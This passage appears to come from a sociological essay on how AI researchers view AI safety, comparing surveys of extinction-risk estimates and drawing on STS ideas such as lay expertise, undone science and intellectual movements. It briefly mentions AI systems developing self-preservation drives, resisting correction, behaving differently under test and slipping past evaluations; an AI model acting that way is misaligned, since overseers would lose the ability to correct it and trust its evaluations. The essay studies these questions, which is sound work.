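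AI safety advocates now cite these figures publicly. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that the median view among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That figure is correct for the latest wave, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

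Other surveys use a much lower threshold for disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so this result is not comparable with a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

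### Asking for the biggest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to let researchers name their own concerns. All five team members work in the science and technology studies department at University College London. They wrote to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers on a large online archive, and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations.

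Of these people, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding the result unhelpful. One researcher drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then settled on 51 and gave each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control appeared in 4.0 per cent, and existential risk in 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

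O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. How strong a corrective it is depends partly on how the team divided its categories. The team counted the worry that powerful systems will not do what people want, which is the core of the AI safety argument, separately from existential risk. If no answer fell into both categories, together they come to 7.4 per cent, which would put them fourth, just ahead of jobs. But combining related categories adds more to the totals for other worries. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worry about how people use AI remains much more common than worry about losing control of it.

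Karanam, the survey's main coder, is more cautious than the paper. She writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology into more mainstream thinking about AI. She also reports that the share of worried researchers was about the same in universities and industry.

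Answers also varied with what people expected AI to become. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The sceptics were more likely to name hype (10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent).

### How both results can be true

Many machine learning researchers think AI could cause human extinction, but few name it as their top worry. AI Impacts found that the median researcher put the chance at 5 or 10 per cent, while the UCL team found that only 3 per cent worried about extinction most. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misuse. They also suggest that belief in the danger is not limited to a small minority. If three researchers in a hundred were certain of extinction and the rest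 thought it impossible, the UCL team would still have found 3 per cent, but AI Impacts would have recorded a median of zero.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern various outcomes over the next thirty years deserved. In the fourth wave, 83 per cent said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77 per cent said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. This is much the same order as in the UCL survey. But a question about researchers' single biggest worry could not have shown that nearly half thought the AI safety scenario deserved serious concern.

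In October 2026, the news site Cybernews put both kinds of question to 103 AI researchers, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The largest group, 37.9 per cent, chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Such a small poll by a news site is weak evidence about the whole profession, but it does show that the two answers can occur together.

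An advocate of AI safety might reply that the two answers are inconsistent. If 5 per cent is meant literally, it amounts to hundreds of millions of expected deaths, and anybody who believed it should rank it as their greatest worry. But people may not rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. They may name the danger they already see, or the one they could do something about. Someone with a small chance of a fatal illness may worry more about next month's rent without doubting the doctor's estimate.

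Alternatively, respondents may not mean the 5 per cent literally. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, to her knowledge, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. She adds that many respondents gave much higher figures, which could hardly all have been meant as tiny ones. These are good reasons to doubt that most respondents meant one in a million, but they do not show that 5 per cent is any more accurate than 1 or 10. The survey does establish that most respondents were not prepared to call the risk negligible.

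### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues say that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also object that asking for a probability reveals little about how uncertain researchers are and doesn't let them define the risk in their own way. They point out that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk.

Part of this is unfair. AI Impacts asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule as well as extinction, and half of its respondents were asked about those everyday risks first. It also emphasises how much its results change with the wording of the questions. But a probability is a poor way to record the view that nobody can know. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors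 put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group said that far too little was known for any estimate. A median of the numerical answers would leave that last group out.

Grace acknowledges that the forecasts are inconsistent and probably unreliable. She defends asking for them because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. Her defence is enough for judging whether the profession had reached a consensus, which doesn't depend on how well researchers forecast.

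Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because many of them came from what he called "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate the profession's concern.

Grace has tried to estimate how many people declined to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave those who declined a link where they could explain why, and only twelve replied. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. From these few replies, Grace says that opinion might explain about a tenth of refusals, though she thinks this unlikely.

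About 85 of every hundred people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not answer. If a tenth of those were sceptics who stayed away on purpose, they would make up eight or nine of the hundred. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who did answer, the median for all one hundred would fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which, according to Grace, was still 5 per cent. The weak point is the assumption about the other non-respondents, because AI Impacts could compare their demographics with those of respondents but not their opinions.

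People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave very different answers to a similar questionnaire beforehand, with a mean of 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI Impacts' respondents were plainly not that kind of group, though a milder bias would be harder to spot. Selection could also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

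In turn, Grace criticises the UCL survey's response rate, which she gives as 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for her 2023 wave. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6 per cent. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Of the 99,516 people the UCL team invited, 7.6 per cent (7,595) started the survey, 5.3 per cent finished it, and 4.3 per cent gave answers that the team analysed. Grace's 15 per cent includes everybody who answered anything, so it is unfair to compare it with the UCL team's 4 per cent. A fairer comparison is between people who finished, 14 per cent in her survey and 5.3 per cent in theirs. AI Impacts still did considerably better, although its own rate fell to 10 per cent in the fourth wave.

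She also objects that the UCL team left out a fifth of the finished surveys. According to the paper, the team kept those from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. That would mean more than a thousand people completed the survey without ticking it, which seems a lot, and the paper does not discuss it. Grace's complaint that the team chose its population opaquely is weaker, because the 2026 paper explains where the names came from and how the team drew them at random.

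Her strongest evidence against bias also weakens the survey as a source of expert judgement. She looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that strongly concerned respondents produced the headline figure, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. In Collins and Evans's terms, these machine learning specialists are laypeople on this matter.

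### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 researchers, tries to explain the disagreement by differences in what people know. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. About 9 per cent of respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the study.

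Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. People who thought advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these world views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

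The evidence for two separate camps is weaker than the labels suggest. Field counted any correlation between statements above 0.25 as a link. That is a fairly low threshold, and correlations of that size can easily arise when people are spread evenly between two extremes. About 43 per cent of respondents thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with a statement from each side.

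Field then argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. One example is instrumental convergence, which covers self-preservation and the gathering of resources. The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The remaining 63 per cent, whom the paper describes as unfamiliar with the term, had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

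Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be less sceptical of the warnings. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn AI off, against 41 per cent of the rest. But concern may have led people to learn the terms, since someone who thinks the danger is real has more reason to read about it than someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. The sample also included safety researchers, who knew the terms and shared the concern, and this would produce some correlation even if reading had never changed anybody's mind. The correlation was also modest, at -0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

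Field tested whether a short reading would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to claim an effect. A five-minute reading is a weak test of what thorough study would do, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, if ignorance explained most of the scepticism, a good short summary would probably have changed more people's opinions.

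AI Impacts' data are also hard to reconcile with the idea. The researchers who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everybody else, 5 per cent, and those who had thought a lot about them gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. In Field's sample, 51 per cent agreed that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation, although most of them did not know the technical name for this.

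Field also reports that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could conclude from this that people fear AI because they do not understand how engineers build it, and would have the same kind of evidence as Field. Under Bloor's symmetry rule, a sociologist would ask what both groups had read and why. General technical knowledge also varied within the sample, and about 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard account of what a program does when it learns from data.

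### Researchers and the public

Researchers are much more positive than the public about AI as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public in a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, against 28 per cent of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, but the results did not differ substantially when the team looked only at researchers based in Britain.

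Researchers and the public disagree mainly about benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21.2 per cent of the public did. Researchers can therefore view AI favourably overall and still worry seriously about it, so the 87 per cent does not show that they rejected AI safety.

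Researchers come closest to a consensus against the AI safety argument on whether current methods will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also report, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. In Field's sample only 27 per cent thought that existing methods could do so, and safety researchers were much more likely to agree than academics. Like the dates in Etzioni's poll, these answers concern how and when AGI might arrive, and people who doubt that current methods will produce it may still think it would be dangerous. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Among the AAAI members, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

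Researchers' views on this have been changing. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4 per cent of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 22.3 per cent thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the fourth wave of AI Impacts' survey, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if the pace stayed the same. The share who preferred a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. Safety research had far broader support, with 72 per cent wanting more or much more of it.

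### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues also draw a conclusion about who is certain, based on the "certainty trough", an idea the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed from his study of nuclear missile guidance. The people who do the technical work are often rather uncertain, because they know how much can go wrong. People one step away, who are committed to the technology but do not make it, are the most confident. Opponents and strangers, who are further away still, are uncertain again. The confident people in the middle form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work. The phrase "distance lends enchantment", which Collins brought into STS, describes only the first half of this pattern, in which confidence grows with distance from the laboratory.

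O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis that distance lends enchantment in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. This might count against AI safety if its theorists are one step removed from the engineering and more certain than the engineers. However, the data do not establish the hypothesis. The study found that researchers have many different worries, but members of a group can disagree widely while each is quite sure of their own view. The sample also did not include the people whom the theory expects to be most certain, such as executives, investors and commentators.

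The surveys can compare researchers only with the public, and that comparison does not fit the phrase. When asked how AI companies should be allowed to use text and images for training, 25 per cent of the public said they did not know, against 5 per cent of researchers. Bao and colleagues also classed more of the public than of the scientists as ambiguous in their views. These results fit the far side of MacKenzie's trough, where people with little connection to a technology are unsure about it, but they do not cover the middle.

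Field's survey comes closer to testing whether researchers agreed that the warnings were wrong. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and safety researchers averaged 1.29. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 3.27 and 1.57. The averages alone don't show that safety researchers were more certain, because strong and opposite opinions among academics can also produce an average near the middle. The spread of the answers suggests that many academics did hold such opinions. Only about ten safety researchers took part, too few to represent their field.

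It is also unclear who is closest to the technology. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its fourth wave under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. If the technology means the most capable models, many university researchers are a step removed from it, and the trough would be a reason to distrust their confidence too. The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI. This is the opposite of what one would expect if being closer to the technology made people more doubtful, though people who work for companies selling AI also have an interest in believing that the public worries too much.

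## Does the STS defence of outside critics extend to AI safety?

Machine learning researchers gave the warnings little attention without ever reaching a considered verdict against them, which leaves the question of why. STS scholars have spent decades studying experts who overlook a sound point because of who makes it, and they would recognise several features of AI safety's early history. The AAAI panel traced the worry to novels and films, and an anonymous AAAI fellow compared Bostrom to Donald Trump instead of answering him. Meanwhile, some of those raising the alarm had learned enough mathematics to publish technical papers.

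The argument so far is about fair treatment. A stronger defence would be that the outsiders knew something the official experts did not. Whether that defence applies to AI safety researchers depends on how much they have in common with the critics who had such knowledge. The AIDS treatment activists of the 1980s and 1990s are a closer match than the sheep farmers because, like AI safety researchers, they entered a technical field, learned its language and ended up inside its institutions.

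### How AIDS activists earned a hearing

In the mid-1980s, AIDS activists in the United States pressed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve experimental drugs faster, and some set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven treatments. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how, by the end of the decade, the activists had realised that fast approval was little use when there were few drugs to approve, and had turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. Demonstrations at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 each drew more than a thousand people and made officials pay attention. But demonstrating was no way to explain what was wrong with a trial's design, and most treatment activists preferred to negotiate.

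The AIDS activists began by learning the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film at Harvard, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members of ACT UP, the best-known protest group. Brenda Lein went home from her first meeting in San Francisco with a foot-high stack of papers about a single substance. She read it about ten times before deciding that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own lingo. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the first lecture Harrington gave the researchers, but said Harrington had since become an important contributor. Once the activists could discuss viral assays, the researchers' own norms obliged them to consider the activists' arguments on their merits.

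The activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients. This gave them leverage, because a trial fails if patients will not enrol or do not follow its rules, and the activists had persuaded researchers that they knew what patients wanted. Their right to speak for patients was less clear. One activist, who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, like the researchers, and they were often more radical than the gay men they spoke for.

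AIDS activists' best arguments combined a moral point with a scientific one. Early AIDS trials recruited mostly middle-class white men, and activists said it was unfair to deny everyone else access to experimental drugs. With support from some biostatisticians, they also argued that a trial on a narrow group cannot show how a drug will work in the wider range of people who will take it. Researchers who wanted uniform groups of patients had to answer both points and were increasingly on the defensive.

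The activists could also draw on existing criticisms of trials from within medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary practice to get an answer that helps doctors. John James, a former computer programmer who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, came across the distinction in a book on ethics and passed it on to his readers.

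The activists could contribute to the medical argument because they knew how patients behaved. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that might have kept him from going blind, but its rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate was putting off treatment so that he would still qualify for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took other medicines during them. Rules intended to keep the data clean were therefore making some of it unreliable, and a researcher who looked only at the protocol would not have known.

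AIDS activists won support for clinical trials with wider entry rules and more varied patients, and for letting participants take other medicines during a trial. They gained full votes on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drugs, and represented patients at the FDA's advisory meetings. Even so, Epstein calls their influence advisory, and thinks they mostly wanted to take part in science rather than replace its methods.

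Success also divided the activists. As the leading activists absorbed the researchers' way of thinking and hopes of a quick cure faded, some came to support the strict trials they had once attacked, because they badly wanted to know which drugs worked. Others accused them of conservatism and of losing touch with patients. Epstein uses borrowed terms for the two groups, "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The gap between them reproduced within the movement the division between experts and laypeople that it had set out to weaken. Disputes over strategy and resentment of white men's easier access to officials contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had fundamentally co-opted the insiders.

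### AI safety beside the AIDS activists

The table compares the AIDS activists with the AI safety field up to about 2015, before many of its people worked at the companies building AI.

| Feature | AIDS treatment activists | AI safety until about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand experience of the harm | Some were ill or dying, and most others came from the communities affected | None, since the harm lay in the future |
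| Technical skill | Mostly self-taught in virology, immunology and statistics; leading researchers came to respect several of them | Some original mathematics; very little hands-on machine learning |
| Whom it spoke for | Patients, whom it could consult, though imperfectly | Humanity, including people not yet born, who had not asked it to |
| Exclusion from official forums | Outside at first, with votes on NIH committees by the early 1990s | No place on the AAAI panel, but famous allies in the press from 2014 |
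| Money | Unusual fund-raising capacity for an oppressed group | Private donors and, later, large philanthropic grants |
| Social background | Mostly white, middle-class and well educated, from a stigmatised minority | An Oxford professor, essayists and the readers of their blogs |
| What it asked for | Access to drugs, better trials and seats on committees | Research on control, and caution about building very capable systems |

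AI safety's money and background weaken its claim to the STS defence less than one might expect. Epstein stresses that the AIDS movement succeeded partly because gay communities already had organisations, political influence and many doctors, teachers and other professionals. STS scholars defended the activists anyway, so education and connections cannot by themselves disqualify a critic. But AI safety researchers lacked the stigma the activists faced, and the illness that gave the activists a right to be heard regardless of what they knew.

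The more serious gap in the comparison is first-hand experience. Sutton and his friends had lived through trials, so they could tell researchers things about them that the researchers did not know. No AI safety researcher in 2010 had lived through a loss of control. They had only arguments, which anyone could check without meeting them, and an argument is no stronger because an outsider makes it.

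AI safety also had nothing that machine learning researchers needed. A trial cannot run without patients, but a team training an image classifier could ignore MIRI without harming its work. Lacking that leverage, the movement relied on donors and famous supporters, whose help did not require the researchers' agreement.

In their technical work, AI safety researchers also neglected a tactic that had helped the activists. James found an existing dispute among doctors and backed the side that suited patients. Computer scientists already worked on verifying that programs behave as intended, so AI safety researchers could have entered the profession as their allies. MIRI's paper on self-updating programs was a partial step towards this, but MIRI's policy was to choose questions that did not fit established methods, so few professors had a stake in the answers.

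### Expertise or framing

STS scholars defend outsiders on two grounds. Collins and Evans defend them for what they can contribute. They accept that governments should listen to people besides certified scientists, but complain that their colleagues in STS had never said where to stop, which they call the problem of extension. They later wrote that they were arguing against the belief, then dominant in STS, that giving ordinary citizens more rights and scientific experts less influence would fix how policy uses science.

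Their remedy depends on separating expertise from stakes, which gives every decision a technical part and a political part. They illustrate the difference by imagining that a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the Chernobyl accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have held much of the stake without knowing anything about sheep.

The political part is simple to apply to AI. If advanced AI could kill everybody, everybody has a stake, and a MIRI member's stake is no larger than a bus driver's. Collins and Evans note that a survey can represent people's stakes and that a proxy can speak for them. Neither a survey nor a proxy works for the technical part, where contributors must respond to the work as it develops. A poll could show how much risk the public will accept, but not whether a system would resist correction.

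On the technical part, the answer depends on the specialism. By Open Philanthropy's account, MIRI's people could do original work in a small area of mathematical logic, so Collins and Evans would admit them to a discussion of how a program might reason about its own successors. Few of them could contribute to machine learning, so most would count as citizens on the behaviour of neural networks. Russell understood both the worry and the field, so he could act as one of Collins and Evans's translators, people who can explain one group of specialists to another. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better if a Greenpeace scientist, or Wynne himself, had put their case to the officials.

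Collins and Evans sometimes want the public to have less say. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a speeding train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and left no rails beyond the point of impact, and that wheels or rails could have made the crash worse for the flask. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fires. Viewers saw the plane burn and concluded that the additive had failed, although specialists noted that the crash was more severe than planned and that much of the fuel had not burned.

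People who judge the dangers of AI by watching a demonstration largely cannot tell what they have seen, whether the machine charms or frightens them. On this version of the defence, newspapers' interest in what Musk and Hawking thought about AI did not count in AI safety's favour, but the arguments of the field's few specialists deserved a hearing on their own merits.

Sheila Jasanoff and Wynne replied to Collins and Evans in June 2003, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* and *Seasick on the Third Wave* respectively. Wynne (2008) was still complaining that Collins and Evans, among others, had misunderstood him. He had been criticising the "deficit model", which explains public dissent by the public's lack of knowledge, and he asked whether the dispute was about expertise or about "concerns and meanings". On this view, working out which outsiders know as much as the scientists is not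 enough, because somebody has already decided what the scientists should be asked about, and an outsider may object to that decision without knowing any science.

Wynne's defence of outside critics supports AI safety researchers much better than Collins and Evans's does. Etzioni polled researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, and the AAAI panel asked how to allay the public's anxieties. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked whether people could correct a machine more capable than themselves, a question Wiener had already raised. People can see that this question matters, and that the poll and the panel left it out, without ever having trained a neural network.

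But the same argument supports everybody else who thinks the experts have asked the wrong question, such as an illustrator whose pictures a company used for training or a person denied a loan by a faulty algorithm. They may well think that AI safety, too, has framed the matter badly by putting the control of future systems first. Wynne's criticism also applies to some advocates of AI safety. When Field suggested that sceptical researchers were mainly unfamiliar with safety research, he was using a deficit model, with professionals in the place of the ignorant public.

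### Experts on future models

Framing determines which question to ask, but someone still has to answer it. An engineer who trained this year's language model is probably the best person to ask about next year's, if the two are built in much the same way. She has less authority the more the later system differs from the ones she knows. Collins and Evans call what remains "referred expertise", by analogy with a back injury that causes pain in the leg. The managers of a large physics project, for example, cannot do the work of every specialist under them, but they have done comparable work elsewhere and know what it involves. Referred expertise helps people manage specialists, but Collins and Evans think the public has often given scientists too much credit for it when they speak about distant fields.

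Most of what machine learning researchers said before 2015 about far more capable systems was referred expertise of this sort. Within about five years of the AAAI panel, many researchers had revised its forecast, and advisers to MIRI's funder thought MIRI's mathematics was poor preparation for deep learning. Neither people skilled at building machines nor people who had long thought about superintelligence had reliably predicted what was coming.

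The kind of question matters as well. Collins and Evans use "Golem science" for questions that specialists have not settled yet but probably will, such as whether a genetically modified potato damages rats' stomachs. A "historical science" studies a single course of events that nobody can rerun, such as the long-term weather, and specialists may never settle its questions. In a "reflexive historical science", the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. Their example is climate change, because warming depends partly on political choices about emissions.

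Whether a particular model behaves differently under test is a Golem question, because researchers can change the conditions and repeat the test. But whether people will lose control of AI is a reflexive historical question, because the answer depends on what companies build, what governments allow and how long a firm will wait when a rival is catching up. For such questions, Collins and Evans want specialists in politics, regulation and society in the technical discussion, in addition to the ordinary political debate. On that reasoning, no one group of experts can answer the question of losing control alone, and the relevant experts include machine learning engineers as well as people who study how organisations fail and how regulators lose control of an industry.

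Collins, who like Bostrom had not built an intelligent machine, acted on something like this principle. While studying the controversy over AI, he found that he had joined it, contributing what he knew as a sociologist about the nature of knowledge.

Scientists have also called on stage magicians when they suspected trickery in parapsychology, and in experiments on whether water "remembers" substances once dissolved in it. A magician need not know any biochemistry, but knows a great deal about how to fool an observer. Someone who has spent years watching hackers slip past security checks might similarly be better than most model builders at judging whether a capable system could slip past an evaluation. Collins and Evans were uneasy about the magicians because they suspected that some scientists were using them to dismiss an unwelcome claim without doing the experiments. The same could happen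 to AI risk if companies picked only the outside experts who were likely to reassure them.

### Undone science

Another STS defence of outsiders does not depend on their expertise, because critics can be right that research is missing even if they cannot do it themselves. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009), in *Undone Science*, use the term for research that social movements think would be widely useful but that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored by scientists. They argue that research is expensive and that governments and companies decide what to pay for, so it tends to follow the assumptions and interests of people who already have power. They call this only a tendency, because donors differ, elites disagree with each other, and some work is cheap enough to do without a grant.

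Frickel and colleagues discuss a dispute over chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a body that advises the United States and Canada, argued that governments should presume all chlorinated chemicals dangerous and that industry should give up most uses of them. Regulators were looking for the harmful ones individually, which the critics said could never be finished because there were tens of thousands of such substances, perhaps more. Frickel and colleagues call such a task undoable science. The critics wanted companies to prove that the few chemicals they needed were safe and to develop alternatives to the rest. Industry answered that only evidence about each product counted as science, and the proposal failed.

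Alignment research before 2015 fits the definition of undone science in several respects. A movement outside the universities said the research mattered to everybody. Even the AAAI panel had wanted some research of this kind, yet according to Open Philanthropy, MIRI at first worked on alignment almost alone. Frickel and colleagues add that scientists may damage their reputations by doing undone science, which fits Open Philanthropy's impression that the association with MIRI put some researchers off.

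The explanation for the gap fits AI safety less well. In the chlorine case, an industry had spent decades and a great deal of money on one kind of chemistry, and research on the alternatives had suffered. Nobody was selling superintelligent machines in 2009, and the more obvious reasons for the gap are that most researchers thought such machines were generations away and did not know how to start work on controlling them. Much alignment research may have been impossible when its advocates first called for it, and the doubtful reception of MIRI's papers gives some support to that view. Critics of chlorine could also point to the harm done by DDT and other chlorinated chemicals, whereas advocates of AI safety had no comparable record to cite.

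AI safety also escaped the usual neglect of undone science because its advocates found wealthy people who agreed with them. Frickel and colleagues allow for this when they mention differences among donors and elites, but it makes AI safety an odd example of research that the powerful neglect. Money does not guarantee a new research agenda. In the same article, Gibbon describes a large British breast cancer charity whose supporters raised a great deal for research but thought it improper to tell scientists what to study. Environmental causes of the disease continued to receive little attention.

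The article's account of air pollution comes closest to what happened when professors read MIRI's papers. People living beside refineries in Louisiana and California began to collect air in cheap devices called "buckets", which took a sample over a few minutes and so could catch the worst moments, such as an accident or the burning off of gas. Regulators took 24-hour samples every sixth day and compared them with legal limits on averages over eight hours or a year. Both groups used the same laboratory method to analyse the air, so officials had to take individual bucket results seriously, and a government laboratory's tests helped the activists show that the chemicals did not come from the bucket itself. But when activists announced that one sample near a refinery held 29 times the legal limit of benzene, officials correctly objected that a few minutes of air cannot break a limit on a long-term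 average. Their objection did not settle whether short peaks were making people ill.

MIRI's mathematics gave it a similar shared method. Professors could check its proofs, but Soares thought their standard for running times did not apply to MIRI's problem. He had a point, as the residents did about the peaks. However, the residents could show that there was benzene in the air, whereas MIRI had to persuade reviewers that its problem mattered before it could persuade them that the usual standard did not apply.

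### AI safety as an intellectual movement

*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) is an interview on MIRI's website with the sociologist about a theory he published with Neil Gross on how such movements succeed. Frickel and Gross define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised attempt to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They see such movements as always political, because anyone who wants to change what a field studies also wants to change who gets its jobs, money and attention.

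Frickel and Gross offer four conditions as a starting point, not as tested laws. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as grants and posts, if it has places where members can meet and recruit, and if members present their ideas in ways that fit what people in the field already care about. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the theory, mentions laboratories, conferences and academic departments as typical places to recruit.

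AI safety met the conditions unevenly. Turing and Wiener had the standing but founded no movement, and the people who did found one had little standing among AI researchers. LessWrong and the Singularity Summit brought in recruits, mostly from outside the field. The movement received funding before the field accepted it. If Open Philanthropy was right about the effect of MIRI's style, the movement did worst at presentation. Russell warned about badly chosen objectives in terms that AI researchers use every day, so the theory implies that his version should spread further than Yudkowsky's.

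But a movement can meet these conditions whether or not it is right. Frickel told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. His example was climate change, where deniers organised first and blocked policy for years although the scientists had better data. A movement's success or failure therefore doesn't show whether its case is good. The blog also doubts that the theory is as general as claimed, since it lists conditions but gives little account of how they worked in particular cases. It remarks that its own favourite approach to social science would count as such a movement. The label is so broad that it is hardly evidence for or against AI safety.

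### Interests on both sides

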